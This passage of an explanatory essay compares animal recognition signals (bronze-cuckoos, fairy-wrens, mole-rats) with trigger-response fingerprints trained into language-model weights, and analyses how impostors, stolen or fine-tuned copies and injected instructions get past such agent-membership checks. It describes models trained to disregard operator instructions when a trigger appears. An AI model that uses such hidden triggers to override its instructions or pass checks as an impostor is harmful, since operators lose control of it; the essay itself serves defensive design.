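The little bronze-cuckoo of northern Australia faces a stricter host. Its main host there, a small songbird called the large-billed gerygone, often rejects a cuckoo chick within hours of hatching, before the cuckoo can throw out the gerygone's own young. At the site near Cairns where Noh and colleagues worked, gerygones reject 69% of cuckoo chicks. They judge chicks partly by sight. When the researchers trimmed the down feathers of newly hatched chicks in earlier work, gerygones sometimes rejected their own young. They rejected trimmed cuckoos far more often, so they must also have been using some other cue.

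To find out whether that cue was the begging call, the researchers recorded chicks on the day they hatched. The cuckoos' calls matched the gerygones' in all five measures of pitch but were shorter. Cuckoos that the hosts later rejected had shorter calls than gerygones, while accepted cuckoos had calls of intermediate length that did not differ significantly from gerygones'. The researchers suggest that hosts may use call length to detect cuckoos. The evidence is thin, since it comes from seven gerygone chicks, four accepted cuckoos and three rejected ones. Call length also did not differ significantly between accepted and rejected cuckoos, which is the most important comparison (P = .79).

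A chick's call may also not be distinctive enough to use on its first day. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, on a related gerygone in New Caledonia, argues that begging calls usually take on a definite structure only when chicks are three or four days old. Those gerygones usually eject a cuckoo chick within 24 hours of its hatching, so they more likely rely on sight.

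Gerygones do not seem to rely on a cuckoo chick being alone in the nest to reject it. In 2017 they rejected 13 of 32 cuckoos that were alone and two of eight that shared the nest with gerygone chicks, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the second group is too small to rule out a real effect. Gerygones also often reject a cuckoo before any of their own eggs have hatched, when they have no chick of their own to compare it with. The researchers infer that gerygones compare the cuckoo with an internal template.

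As the cuckoos grew older, their calls became less like a gerygone's, and by day 7 a statistical test could tell the two apart with high accuracy. The difference hardly mattered by then, because gerygones accept any cuckoo that survives its first two days. An impostor doesn't need to keep up its imitation if the verifier checks only on arrival.

The same researchers moved 24 cuckoo eggs to nests of the lovely fairy-wren, which this cuckoo is not known to parasitize. Predators took most of the eggs and chicks, but the 12 cuckoos recorded did not shift their begging calls towards the new host's. This cuckoo species may be unable to adjust its call. But the cuckoos grew as fast as those raised by gerygones, which suggests that the fairy-wrens fed them well despite the wrong call. If so, the chicks had no feedback from which to learn the right one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these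 explanations, and the researchers propose repeating it with a host that feeds poor mimics less.

Imperfect mimicry may also be a compromise between several host species. Chicks of another gerygone species that the little bronze-cuckoo parasitizes seem to have shorter calls, though the recordings come from only two nests. A cuckoo chick with a call of medium length might fool both hosts fairly well but not perfectly.

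Resemblance alone does not prove that a parasite has evolved to beat a check. *Host-Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* found that young cuckoos sounded like the young of one babbler species that raises them, but found no such likeness with a second host. Nobody has documented these babblers rejecting cuckoo young. Sounding like the hosts' chicks might simply lead the hosts to bring a young cuckoo more food.

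### How many desertions hit a cuckoo

The rates of 40% for cuckoos and zero for the wrens' own broods do not show how often a desertion is correct. That also depends on how many nests contain a cuckoo. Let p be the share of nests with a cuckoo chick, d the share of those that the wrens desert and f the share of their own broods that they desert by mistake. The share of desertions that hit a cuckoo is

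p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

For illustration, suppose p = 5%, d = 40% and f = 2%. Only d comes from field data. The 2% represents the occasional desertion of a lone wren chick, which nobody has measured as an overall rate. Of 1,000 nests, 50 hold a cuckoo, and the wrens desert 20 of them. The other 950 hold wren chicks, and the wrens desert 19. About half of the deserted nests (20 of 39) therefore held a cuckoo, even though the wrens stay at 98% of the nests that hold their own young.

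*Superb Fairy-wrens (Malurus cyaneus) increase vigilance near their nest* (Feeney and Langmore, 2015) reports that cuckoos parasitized between 0% and 37% of nests each breeding season from 1999 to 2013 at one site in the Canberra area, from a total of 1,297 nests. The table uses the same assumed error rates across that range and counts every parasitized nest as one where a cuckoo hatches.

| Nests with a cuckoo | Cuckoos deserted per 1,000 nests | Own broods deserted per 1,000 nests | Share of desertions that hit a cuckoo |
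|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 1% | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 83% |
| 37% | 148 | 13 | 92% |

Wrens suppress chick rejection when no adult cuckoos are present in the population, according to Feeney and Langmore. Deserting a nest in a year without cuckoos would only do harm. The wrens' vigilance also depends on what they have seen. After the researchers placed a freeze-dried cuckoo near 15 nests, the wrens spent more time close to the nest, and the effect lasted into the next day. A stuffed honeyeater at 15 other nests had no such effect.

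Whether desertion benefits the host depends on G, the gain from deserting a cuckoo instead of raising it, and L, the loss from deserting a healthy brood. Desertion is beneficial on balance when p × d × G is greater than (1 − p) × f × L. With the assumed rates and 5% of nests parasitized, G would have to be at least 95% of L. G is probably smaller, because desertion does not bring back the brood that the cuckoo destroyed. With 37% parasitized, G need only be about 9% of L. Whether the test benefits the host can therefore change from one season to the next, even if its error rates stay the same.

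The assumed 2% may also be too low. Feeney and Langmore cite recognition errors in more than 30% of cases among reed warblers whose nests held a well-matched model egg, and 15% among weavers. Those figures concern eggs, and nests that do contain an impostor, so they can't simply replace the 2%, but they show that errors become common when the impostor's sign is close to the member's.

The same arithmetic applies to a verifier for AI agents. If nearly all claimants are members, most of the agents it rejects may be members too, even when its false rejection rate is low. The number of rejections is then a poor measure of how many attacks it has stopped.

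### Passwords that a whole group shares

Each fairy-wren mother and her brood have their own note. In some mammals, all members of a much larger group share the same calls, which is closer to what a group of cooperating agents would need.

Naked mole-rats live underground in colonies with a single breeding queen and are hostile to strangers. Their most common call is the soft chirp, a greeting that other colony members answer. Barker, Veviurko and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural transmission of vocal dialect in the naked mole-rat*, recorded 36,190 soft chirps from 166 animals in seven colonies. They trained a program on features such as pitch and duration, and it could predict which colony a chirp came from, so each colony has a dialect. The program could also tell individuals within a colony apart by their chirps.

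When nine mole-rats heard recorded chirps, they answered those from their own colony more often than those from other colonies. To test whether the animals were recognising familiar individuals, the researchers made artificial chirps that had the colony's typical features but matched no known member. The mole-rats answered these more often than artificial chirps in a foreign dialect. They still preferred the home dialect when the test chamber contained bedding with another colony's scent.

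These tests measured replies to a loudspeaker, not whether a colony would admit a stranger with the right dialect, so they give no false acceptance rate. The animals preferred a chamber with chirps playing to a silent one, whichever colony the chirps came from. Mole-rats may well combine dialect with smell and other cues when deciding whether to attack or tolerate another animal.

To find out whether the dialect is learned, the researchers moved three pups to foreign colonies early in life and tested their chirps at least six months later. The program, choosing among five colonies, assigned 95%, 68% and 59% of the three pups' chirps to the colony that had raised them. Two pups that grew up in the colony where they were born scored 99%. The sample is small because queens breed rarely and not at the same time, but the three results agree. As with fairy-wren chicks, the sign indicates where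 an animal grew up but little about its parentage. The two lower scores also show that a member can know the secret imperfectly.

A shared dialect has to be maintained. One of the colonies lost two queens during the study. While it had no queen, its members' chirps varied more and the program was worse at recognising the colony. The dialect became more uniform again once a new queen took over. It is hard to tell from one colony what the queen contributes, since her death also brings fighting and other upheaval. Whatever the cause, both kinds of error are harder to avoid when members' signs become less alike.

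In some bats, a newcomer can acquire a group's call. Female greater spear-nosed bats roost in stable groups of mostly unrelated animals, and each group shares a screeching call. The biologist Janette Boughman moved bats between captive groups and reported in 1998 that the calls of newcomers and residents both changed until they resembled each other. The more recent *Vocal convergence during formation of social relationships in vampire bats* shows that social contact also makes vampire bats' calls more alike. A call acquired this way is evidence of long association, so it keeps out a stranger that has just arrived but not one that the group has tolerated for long enough.

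A bat may not need to interact with the animals it learns from. In *Crowd vocal learning induces vocal dialects in bats*, researchers raised 14 Egyptian fruit bat pups with their mothers in three separate chambers. For a year, loudspeakers played recordings of other bats' calls, imitating the noise of 100 to 200 adults. The pitch of the recordings differed between chambers and influenced the pitch of the pups' own calls.

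Cowbirds, by contrast, do not have to learn their password. The brown-headed cowbird lays its eggs in other species' nests, so a young cowbird that learned its identity from the birds around it would learn the wrong one. In 2001 Mark Hauber and colleagues suggested that the species' chatter call serves as a password. They found that six-day-old cowbird nestlings begged more in response to recorded chatter than to other birds' sounds. They proposed that a young cowbird responds to chatter without being taught, and that hearing it prompts the bird to learn its species' appearance and other sounds.

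Here the young cowbird is the verifier, and whoever gives the chatter is the claimant. An unlearned password needs no teaching, and foster parents cannot replace it with their own. But it is the same throughout the species, so cowbirds cannot use it to tell one family or group from another, and no individual can change it. If another species evolved a good imitation of the chatter, cowbirds could respond only by evolving in turn. Each generation of fairy-wrens and mole-rats learns its secret afresh, so every nest or colony can have a different one, but this also gives outsiders an opportunity to learn it.

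### Anyone in the nest can hear the call

The fairy-wren's incubation call is not secret. The father and a cuckoo embryo both hear it, predators use it to find nests, and researchers record it. If the call protects the wrens, that is because the cuckoo has too little time to learn the note, or cannot learn or reproduce it.

Neither limit applies to machines. In the playback experiments, adult fairy-wrens responded to their own chicks' begging calls played from a loudspeaker, and mole-rats answered artificial chirps that researchers had built from measurements of the colony's dialect. Nobody tested whether a nest or colony would accept a loudspeaker, but anyone with a microphone could record the calls, and they were easy to reproduce.

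How slowly an outsider learns a password depends on the outsider, so the password itself can't be relied on to slow others down. A cuckoo embryo that hears the call hundreds of times still hatches without a good copy, but a program that receives a password once can store it exactly and send it again a moment later. A recognition secret for software therefore has to stay hidden from outsiders or be used in a way that makes overhearing it useless.

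## Storing a recognition secret in model weights

Programmers built recognition secrets into software long before language models existed. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that a team of its computer scientists had won a tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma with programs that recognised one another. In this game, two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. A player that defects against a cooperator scores 5, and the cooperator scores nothing. The rules allowed no communication except through moves, so the Southampton programs opened every game with an agreed series of moves and checked whether the opponent did the same.

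Each program cooperated for the rest of the game if it recognised a team-mate and defected if it met a stranger. Ordinary members also let a designated leader exploit them so that the leader would finish first. The team's own paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), reports that the entry consisted of four teams of 28 programs, 112 in all, and that the winner finished 13% ahead of the best competing player. A press report, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, put the number of programs at 60. But *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, who entered rival teams, also counts 112 Southampton programs among the 223 entries, though they are unsure that all 112 worked together.

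A team that makes up half the field has a large advantage, but the code also worked for small teams. In the researchers' simulations with five team members and 18 other programs, a team member won 96% of the tournaments.

In those simulations, one move in ten came out wrong at random, which could spoil the opening sequence. With a plain four-move code, two members would recognise each other only 43% of the time, because all eight of their moves had to be correct. For the 2004 tournament, the team spread its four-bit code over seven moves so that a player could still read it after any single error. By Rogers and colleagues' formula, this raised mutual recognition to 72%. An opponent playing at random would still be falsely accepted one time in eight, because the team used two of the 16 possible codes, one for leaders and one for ordinary members.

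Short codes can match by accident. In a 2005 league, Slany and Kienreich found two entries that settled into steady cooperation with their own program, apparently because that program's normal play had set off a trigger in them. A rival could also learn a team's code by playing against its members. Rogers and colleagues thought this unlikely because each pair of programs met only once, but as a precaution their programs kept checking the moves of a recognised team-mate and began to defect if it stopped playing as expected.

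### Training a model to answer a trigger

The Southampton programmers could write their recognition code directly into each program. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, so developers have to train the secret in. They already do this for another purpose, using a technique called model fingerprinting. Before releasing a model, they train it to give fixed outputs to a few unusual inputs. If they later suspect someone is running a copy without permission, they send those inputs through the ordinary interface and check for the expected outputs.

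A model's fingerprint has to survive deliberate attempts to remove it, because whoever runs a stolen model wants to hide where it came from. A true member of a group, by contrast, wants to pass the recognition test and can repair a damaged secret. But leaked trigger-response pairs are a greater risk in recognition than in fingerprinting, because outsiders can use them to pose as members.

The first step is to choose the pairs of trigger and response. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), an early work on the method, fingerprinted 11 models and then fine-tuned them (trained them further on other data) to make 51 modified versions. The triggers were strings of random tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Longer, more elaborate triggers survived fine-tuning better than short ones. Random strings hardly affect the model's other behaviour, but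 a filter can easily spot them. An ordinary English sentence is harder to spot, but training a model to answer one with a random word pushes it far from what it would normally write, which harms its general performance.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, found a compromise by choosing responses that are sensible but uncommon. They have a model write the beginning of an English sentence and rank the possible next tokens by probability. They skip the top tokens that together account for 80% of the probability and pick one of the next three at random. For a sentence that broke off after "it's often overlooked until the", the chosen response began with "final".

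In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) use a hash function to choose the responses. They write ten questions and a list of 256 possible responses, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". For each question, they hash the question together with the whole set of questions and the whole list, then use the last byte of the result to select the response. Changing one question therefore reselects all ten responses. This is meant to stop people from claiming a model as their own by pointing to an odd answer it already gives.

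The next step is to fine-tune the model on the pairs without changing the rest of its behaviour. Russinovich and colleagues minimise the sum

L = L_pairs + λ × L_drift

where L_pairs is large when the model gives the wrong responses to the triggers, and L_drift is large when its answers to other questions differ from the original model's. They set λ, the weight on the second term, to 1. Training stops once the model gives every required response with a probability of at least 90%. On eight A100 processors, this took between 8 minutes and 10 hours, depending on the model and the run. Nasery and colleagues protect ordinary behaviour in another way, by averaging the weights with the original ones after each training step, with three quarters of the weight on the original. They also mix ordinary text from the original model into the training data.

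The developer then compares standard benchmark scores from before and after the training, to check that ordinary behaviour has not changed. In the Chain & Hash tests, most scores moved by less than 2%, and the largest fall was 6.2%, on school mathematics problems. One model became 47% better at following instructions, which Russinovich and colleagues attribute to the varied prompts in the training data. This improvement shows that the training changed more than the answers to ten questions.

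To test a model, the verifier sends the triggers, compares the beginning of each answer with the expected response and counts the matches. This test does not require access to the weights.

### Instructions can hide the answer

An agent usually works under a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which can keep the model from giving the expected response to a trigger. Russinovich and colleagues told fingerprinted models to talk like a pirate, or to refuse any question that wasn't about the weather, and the fingerprints failed in every model that hadn't been trained to handle such prompts. After training with varied system prompts, random triggers worked more than 99% of the time and natural questions 83% of the time on average.

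Nasery and colleagues report a similar result for their own method. Additional instructions reduced matches from 99% to 55%, and training with system prompts restored them to 98.5%. But when Russinovich and colleagues tested that method with their pirate-style prompts, it matched less than 10% of the time. An optional setting raised this to about 90%, but the model then no longer reliably followed its system prompt on ordinary questions.

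To answer a trigger under any instructions, the model has to learn to disregard the operator's instructions when the trigger appears, which is a drawback for agents. Someone who chooses this kind of secret should test whether it works under the system prompts the agents will use, and whether the agents still obey those prompts. Software that rewrites messages in transit can also interfere. When another model paraphrased the Chain & Hash triggers, matches fell from 99% to 79%, and when it paraphrased the answers instead, only two of ten still matched.

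### How many pairs fit, and how many survive

Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 trigger-response pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. They say earlier work had used at most 100. With English triggers and random responses, the model's performance suffered beyond 256 pairs.

Storing pairs in a model is easier than preserving them through further training. When researchers fine-tuned a model holding 1,024 pairs on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, 77% of the pairs survived. With 8,192 pairs, more than 60% survived, or over 4,900. A model that stores more pairs therefore loses a larger share of them but still keeps more in total. Without the measures that protect ordinary behaviour, 97% of 1,024 pairs survived, but the average benchmark score was 58.0 instead of 61.1. With those measures, only 9% of pairs with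 random responses survived, so survival depends heavily on choosing sensible responses.

Users also merge models by combining the weights of two models of the same design. Nasery and colleagues averaged their fingerprinted model with Llama's instruction-trained version. When the fingerprinted model made up 90% of the mixture, 95% of the 1,024 pairs survived. Survival fell to 61% when the fingerprinted model's share was 50%, and to 11% when its share was 20%. That 11% is still over 100 matches, while an unrelated model that matches one pair in a hundred would produce about ten. The verifier should also measure how many pairs the other model in the merge matches alone, because a related model may match more often than an unrelated one.

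Quantization does less harm. It compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. In the Chain & Hash tests, quantizing to 8 bits reduced the probability of the right response by less than half a percentage point for most models and by less than 2.5 points at worst. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), whose method generates the fingerprint's weights from a text description, found that fingerprints still worked after quantization. Most of its models also kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on Alpaca and on medical conversations.

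However, studies disagree about how well fingerprints survive fine-tuning and merging. Russinovich and colleagues fully fine-tuned two models and counted how many trials would give a 99% chance of two correct answers. Six or fewer trials were enough in 39 of 48 combinations of model, training data, trigger type and system prompt, although the worst case needed 270. In *DNF* (2026), two lighter rounds of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples each erased all the Chain & Hash fingerprints, while all those made by Instructional Fingerprinting survived. *DNF* attributes the loss to Chain & Hash's use of natural questions. It also found that Instructional Fingerprinting held up well in merged models, whereas *KinGuard* (2026) found that merging quickly erased both kinds of fingerprint but left KinGuard's own almost intact.

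*DNF* ran its merging comparison on a Mistral model, and *KinGuard* merged a Llama 2 model with one trained for mathematics, so both results may be right for their own conditions. But both papers propose new methods, which gives the researchers less reason to look for the settings that suit the old ones. A published survival rate is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in another model. Most of these tests also used models with 13 billion weights or fewer.

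A group that wants to rely on trained pairs should measure how well they survive in its own models under every change its members are likely to make. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) offers a useful test plan that covers fine-tuning, merging at nine ratios from 10% to 90%, pruning (which removes parts of the network) and quantization to 8 and 4 bits.

### Counting matches

A single match proves little, because an unrelated model may give the expected response by chance. Suppose it does so with probability 0.01 for each pair. If the matches are independent, the probability of five in a row is

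0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. Nasery and colleagues found that their base model gave the chosen responses with an average probability of 0.014 before fingerprinting. At that rate, five matches would happen by chance about five times in ten billion.

The matches may not be independent. Models learn from much of the same text, so a model that completes one sentence in the uncommon way may be more likely to complete another that way too. The estimate of 0.01 also needs checking. Nasery and colleagues tested public models without fingerprints and found that most gave the expected response with a probability well below 0.1 for most pairs. If the true figure were 0.1, five matches would happen by chance once in 100,000 tests. Russinovich and colleagues require only two matches out of ten. They estimate the chance of a single match at 1 in 1,000, which gives a false acceptance about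 once in 22,000 tests. If that chance were 1 in 100, a false acceptance would happen about once in 230 tests.

These figures are for accidental matches, and a deliberate impostor has better odds. Someone who has the original model and knows how Nasery and colleagues choose responses can work out the three candidates for any trigger and guess among them. The probability of guessing five responses correctly is then 1 in 243, and it takes 21 responses to bring it below one in ten billion.

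A trained response also sometimes fails, so the verifier again has to decide where to set the threshold. If 60% of the pairs have survived fine-tuning, a true member will get five out of five right only 8% of the time, so the verifier has to send more triggers and tolerate some misses. The table assumes that matches are independent.

| Matches required | Unrelated model passes (1% chance per pair) | True member fails (60% of pairs survive) |
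|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 92% |
| 5 of 20 | 1.4 in a million | 0.03% |
| 10 of 40 | 6 in a trillion | 0.0002% |

Against an impostor that can narrow each response down to k candidates, Nasery and colleagues give an upper limit. If the verifier sends M triggers and requires m matches, with m larger than M/k, the false acceptance rate is at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

Sending more triggers lowers both the limit and a member's chance of failing. With three candidates, 100 triggers and a pass mark of 50, the limit is 0.4%, and a member with 60% of its pairs intact fails about 2% of the time. With 1,000 triggers and a pass mark of 500, the limit is below one in 10²⁴, and the same member practically never fails.

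But the supply of triggers can run out. Nasery and colleagues advise assuming, in the worst case, that a pair becomes public once someone has tested it, since whoever receives a trigger can recognise it next time. If each check uses 40 fresh pairs, 24,576 pairs are enough for 614 checks, which a busy group of agents could use up in a day.

### Checking a secret and proving it

To prove membership, a claimant needs the right answer or, if it signs its answers, a private key. A verifier needs only a hash of the right answer or the matching public key. Neither of these lets the verifier produce the answer, provided the answer is hard to guess. If the answer is one of 256 listed responses, anyone with the hash can hash all 256 and see which one matches.

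Someone could safely train a public key into a model's weights, because a thief could not use it to sign anything. The model could not sign anything either, so it could recognise other members but not prove its own membership. Agents that must recognise each other need to do both, so if the weights are their only storage, the weights must also contain whatever they use to prove membership.

With trigger-response pairs, an agent's weights let it prove membership but don't necessarily hold everything it needs to verify another agent. Russinovich and colleagues train their models to produce the responses, not the triggers. An agent that has only its weights can answer a trigger but may have no reliable way to come up with one to send. Its operator would have to supply a list of triggers, in the agent's instructions or in an attached program. The agent could then find the right answers by putting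 the same triggers to its own model, so it would need no separate list of answers. But this arrangement makes the pairs a shared secret, so any verifier can pose as a member.

The Chain & Hash test has the same weakness when its owner uses it openly. To prove ownership to a third party, the owner presents the questions, the list of responses and the hash function. The third party works out which response belongs to which question, and can then give the right answers too. This hardly matters in a dispute over who made a model, but a group of agents would have to stop using those question-response pairs.

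A trained pair of trigger and answer is also a poor form of challenge-response. The model always gives the same answer to a given trigger, and gives it to anyone who asks, so an impostor can record answers or relay triggers to a true member. Signing a fresh challenge together with the verifier's name would prevent both attacks, but every bit of the signature must be correct, so ordinary software with a key held outside the model is better suited to producing it.

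Cryptography can also connect a key to the weights themselves. Publishing a hash of a model's weights commits the publisher to those exact weights, because no one can feasibly find other weights with the same hash. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince a verifier that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret.

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, combined the two in an agent that runs on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. He generated all the network's weights from a private key and published their hash. At every step, the agent must prove that it is still using weights generated from that key, without revealing the key. In his tests, the blockchain rejected a substituted network, and the agent ran for 2.36 days without a rejected step.

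The network has only 416 weights, which are pseudorandom numbers generated from a private key and never change. Anyone who copied the key could rebuild the network. A language model's weights can't be generated from a key in this way because they come from training on data. But if the owner published a hash of the model's weight file, a verifier with access to the file could confirm that it was the exact version the owner had committed to. The hash would no longer match after any fine-tuning, whereas trained pairs can survive it.

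### Showing where a model came from

Like the fairy-wren's note, trigger-response pairs can serve as evidence of origin. They can survive changes to the weights, which makes them well suited to showing that one model descends from another. If a model gives enough of the uncommon responses that a developer trained into an earlier checkpoint, someone most likely made it from that checkpoint.

Russinovich and colleagues describe a case in which a developer publishes a fingerprinted model, a second party fine-tunes it and adds its own fingerprint, and a third party fine-tunes the result. Both the developer and the second party can find their fingerprints in the third party's model. To show that its model came first, the developer shows that its fingerprint is also in the second party's version. The method depends on dated public releases, so it cannot settle a dispute between two parties that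 kept their models private.

Their rule of two matches out of ten is also too lenient for this purpose. An outsider could pick ten questions that a model already answers with phrases on the list, such as "Sure", and keep rewording one of them until the hash assigned at least two of those answers to the right questions. About one rewording in 1,500 would do so, and a computer can try that many almost instantly. Requiring eight matches would lower the chance per rewording to below one in 10¹⁷. If all ten had to match, an outsider choosing questions at random would succeed with probability (1/256)¹⁰, less than one in 10²³. Publishing a dated hash of the questions before the model's release would also help, because an outsider could not backdate it.

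A developer can also use pairs to tell which copy a model came from, by giving each recipient a version with a different set of pairs. Recipients might then pool their copies, compare the answers and suppress any that differ. Nasery and colleagues counter this by assigning each pair to a random selection of copies, so that any small group of recipients has some pairs in common. In their tests with 2,048 copies and three recipients colluding, they could nearly always identify at least one of the three once there were more than 2,048 pairs in all, or about 500 in each copy.

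Agents that store their shared secret in model weights need no custodian to hold a key, no connection to a server and no special hardware. Two agents can run the check by exchanging plain text, even through an interface that neither of them controls. Because the secret is part of the weights file, an operator who starts another instance or moves the model to another machine doesn't have to install it separately. For the same reason, a stolen copy of the file also passes the check.

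## What a copy of the weights takes with it

A verifier learns something from a pass only if authorised instances are more likely to pass than impostors are. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much it learns. If the odds are the number of authorised claimants for each impostor, then

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | authorised) / P(pass | impostor)

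where P(pass | authorised) is the probability that an authorised instance passes, and P(pass | impostor) is the same for an impostor.

Trained pairs distinguish authorised instances from unrelated models very well. When the verifier requires five matches from 20 triggers, an authorised instance with 60% of its pairs intact is about 700,000 times as likely to pass as an unrelated model. If 1,000 of each try once, the verifier can be almost certain that any claimant that passes is authorised.

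Suppose instead that the impostors are 1,000 unauthorised copies of the same model. A model's answer depends on its weights, the text it receives, settings such as how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and chance. An exact copy has the same weights, so with the same text and settings it gives every possible answer with the same probability as the original. It therefore passes any test of its answers with the same probability, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If that probability is 98%, about 980 authorised instances and about 980 copies pass, so the odds that an instance is authorised are still even after the check.

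A longer secret, more triggers or a stricter threshold doesn't help distinguish an authorised instance from a copy, because each changes their chances of passing the check equally. Randomness doesn't help either. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, but outputs vary between two authorised instances in the same way as between an authorised instance and a copy.

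A thief can run as many copies as they have computers for, so the odds that a claimant who passes is authorised can easily be worse than even. If 9,000 of 10,000 claimants are copies, only one pass in ten comes from an authorised instance. The ratio can also fall below 1 if the operator has fine-tuned the authorised instances since the theft while the thief runs the original file. If 60% of the authorised instances' pairs survive the fine-tuning and the verifier demands five matches out of five, an authorised instance passes 8% of the time and a copy nearly always, so a pass is evidence that the claimant is an impostor.

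In practice, an authorised instance may have instructions, notes or account access that a thief's copy lacks, and a verifier that asks about these can get a ratio above 1. But the verifier is then relying on information outside the weights, and the trained secret adds nothing to it.

Suzuki generated a small network's weights from a private key. Agents with different keys behaved differently, while two agents with the same key did not diverge. He lists custody of the key among his design's assumptions.

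### Running a secret without finding it

A thief who copies the model can use the secret without finding it among the billions of weights. They only have to run the model and connect it to the verifier, because the weights will produce the right response when the verifier sends the trigger.

This problem also arises in white-box cryptography, which tries to protect a secret key inside a program even from someone who fully controls the computer running it. *How Not to Protect Your IP*, a 2021 study of encryption tools for chip designs, separates two goals in this field. Security against key extraction means an attacker can't get the key out of the program, and security against code lifting means an attacker can't take the program itself and run it elsewhere.

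The second goal matters more for a recognition secret. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a media player that contains a key for decrypting films. A customer who can't extract the key can still copy the whole player and give it to friends. Malicious software on a phone could also copy an entire payment app to another phone, where an attacker could use it at a payment terminal of their choice. The paper concludes that protection against key extraction alone gives no meaningful security in most uses. Even an ideal method of scrambling a program, which revealed only its inputs and outputs, would not prevent this misuse.

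Hiding keys in programs has also proved difficult. In competitions in 2017 and 2019, designers submitted programs with hidden keys for AES, a standard cipher, and attackers extracted the key from every one. Three of the 2019 entries outlasted the competition by only a few weeks. A secret spread across a model's weights may be harder to extract, but anyone with a copy could still run the model.

One proposed defence against code lifting is to make a program awkward to pass on by making it very large and useless unless complete. Language models are already large, but one with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills only 16 gigabytes. A connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer that in about 21 minutes. A thief can also halve the size by quantizing the weights to 8 bits, and trained secrets usually survive this.

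Another defence is to make the program run only inside an application that first asks for a password. Alpirez Bock and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the computer might intercept the password and use it with a copy. Similarly, if a model were trained to answer triggers only when its instructions contain a certain phrase, a thief who could read the instructions might use that phrase with a copy of the model. According to *Security Reductions for White-Box Key Storage*, commercial payment apps therefore add a hardware anchor, a component that an attacker does not get by copying the software.

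A better file format would not prevent copying. Encrypting the weights on disk protects them if the disk is stolen, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011) states that, as a general rule in classical physics, anyone who can read information can copy it without limit. Quantum states are a theoretical exception, because nobody can in general copy an unknown one. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, 2026) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, such states could protect some classes of program from copying.

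### Changing the conduct and keeping the secret

A thief could fine-tune a stolen model to behave differently, for example to pass on confidential data, and other members might still recognise it as a member. Trained pairs often survive fine-tuning, and a verifier that allows for lost pairs will accept a model that has kept most of them.

A thief who fine-tunes the stolen weights can't easily check whether the secret has survived, because they may not know the triggers. But they can fine-tune lightly, try to pass the recognition check, and start again from the stolen file if that fails.

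A more fragile secret would not fix this. If any retraining destroyed the secret, a retrained stolen copy would fail the check, but so would every member whose operator had legitimately updated it. A secret that survives ordinary updates will probably survive similar changes by a thief. The number of surviving pairs roughly indicates how much a model has changed, but not whether the change was harmful.

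How much later training erases depends on the details. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, fine-tuned a 20-billion-weight model to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Among the training examples they placed 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit code that the model had to give in its answer. They then gave the model each customer's details without the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how likely the model considered them. They scored the result as exposure:

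exposure = log₂(number of candidates / rank of the true code)

A code ranked first scores 13.29, the maximum for 10,000 candidates. A code the model had never seen would rank around 5,000th and score about 1.

Each code appeared eight times in training. When all eight appearances came in the last fifth of training, the median exposure was 13.29. When they came in the first fifth, it was 3.68, which corresponds to a rank of about 780. Later training on other material had apparently weakened the memory without removing it. But in these runs, every training step could change the weights equally strongly. When the researchers made the steps smaller towards the end, as developers commonly do, exposure was 8.76 for early codes and only 1.32 for late ones. So it isn't safe to assume that further training will remove a secret from a stolen model or preserve one in a member.

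An attacker can also change an agent's behavior without copying or retraining the model. Otsuka and colleagues note that someone can slip new instructions into an agent's input, steal its credentials or misuse its tools while the model stays the same. The hijacked agent still has the trained secret and still runs on the right computer.

### Distilling the model into another one

An outsider who can't get the weights may still be able to query the model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, so the student learns to imitate the teacher without receiving its weights.

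Whether the student also learns the secret should depend mainly on which questions the outsider asks. An outsider who asks about cooking and programming will almost never send a trigger by chance, so the training data will not contain the secret responses. If the outsider instead trains the student on recorded conversations that include recognition checks, the data will contain the triggers and their responses, and the student can learn them like any other examples.

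Coladangelo, Majenz and Poremba (2020) explain in *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* that nothing can copy-protect a function that users can learn from its inputs and outputs, because they can write their own version. A program that accepts one password and rejects everything else is much harder to learn this way, since almost every attempt is rejected. A model's general abilities are more like the learnable function and its response to an unusual trigger is more like the password program, so distillation should copy the abilities more readily than the secret.

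This argument still needs testing on the models concerned, because a student that imitates its teacher closely might give some of the expected responses without being trained on them, especially if the developer chose responses the teacher was already fairly likely to give. The developer could distil two students, one from the model before it was trained on the pairs and one from the model after, and compare how many triggers each answers correctly. The result also matters for authorised use, since an operator who distils a cheaper model for its own agents may have to train the secret into it separately.

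### What models reveal when questioned

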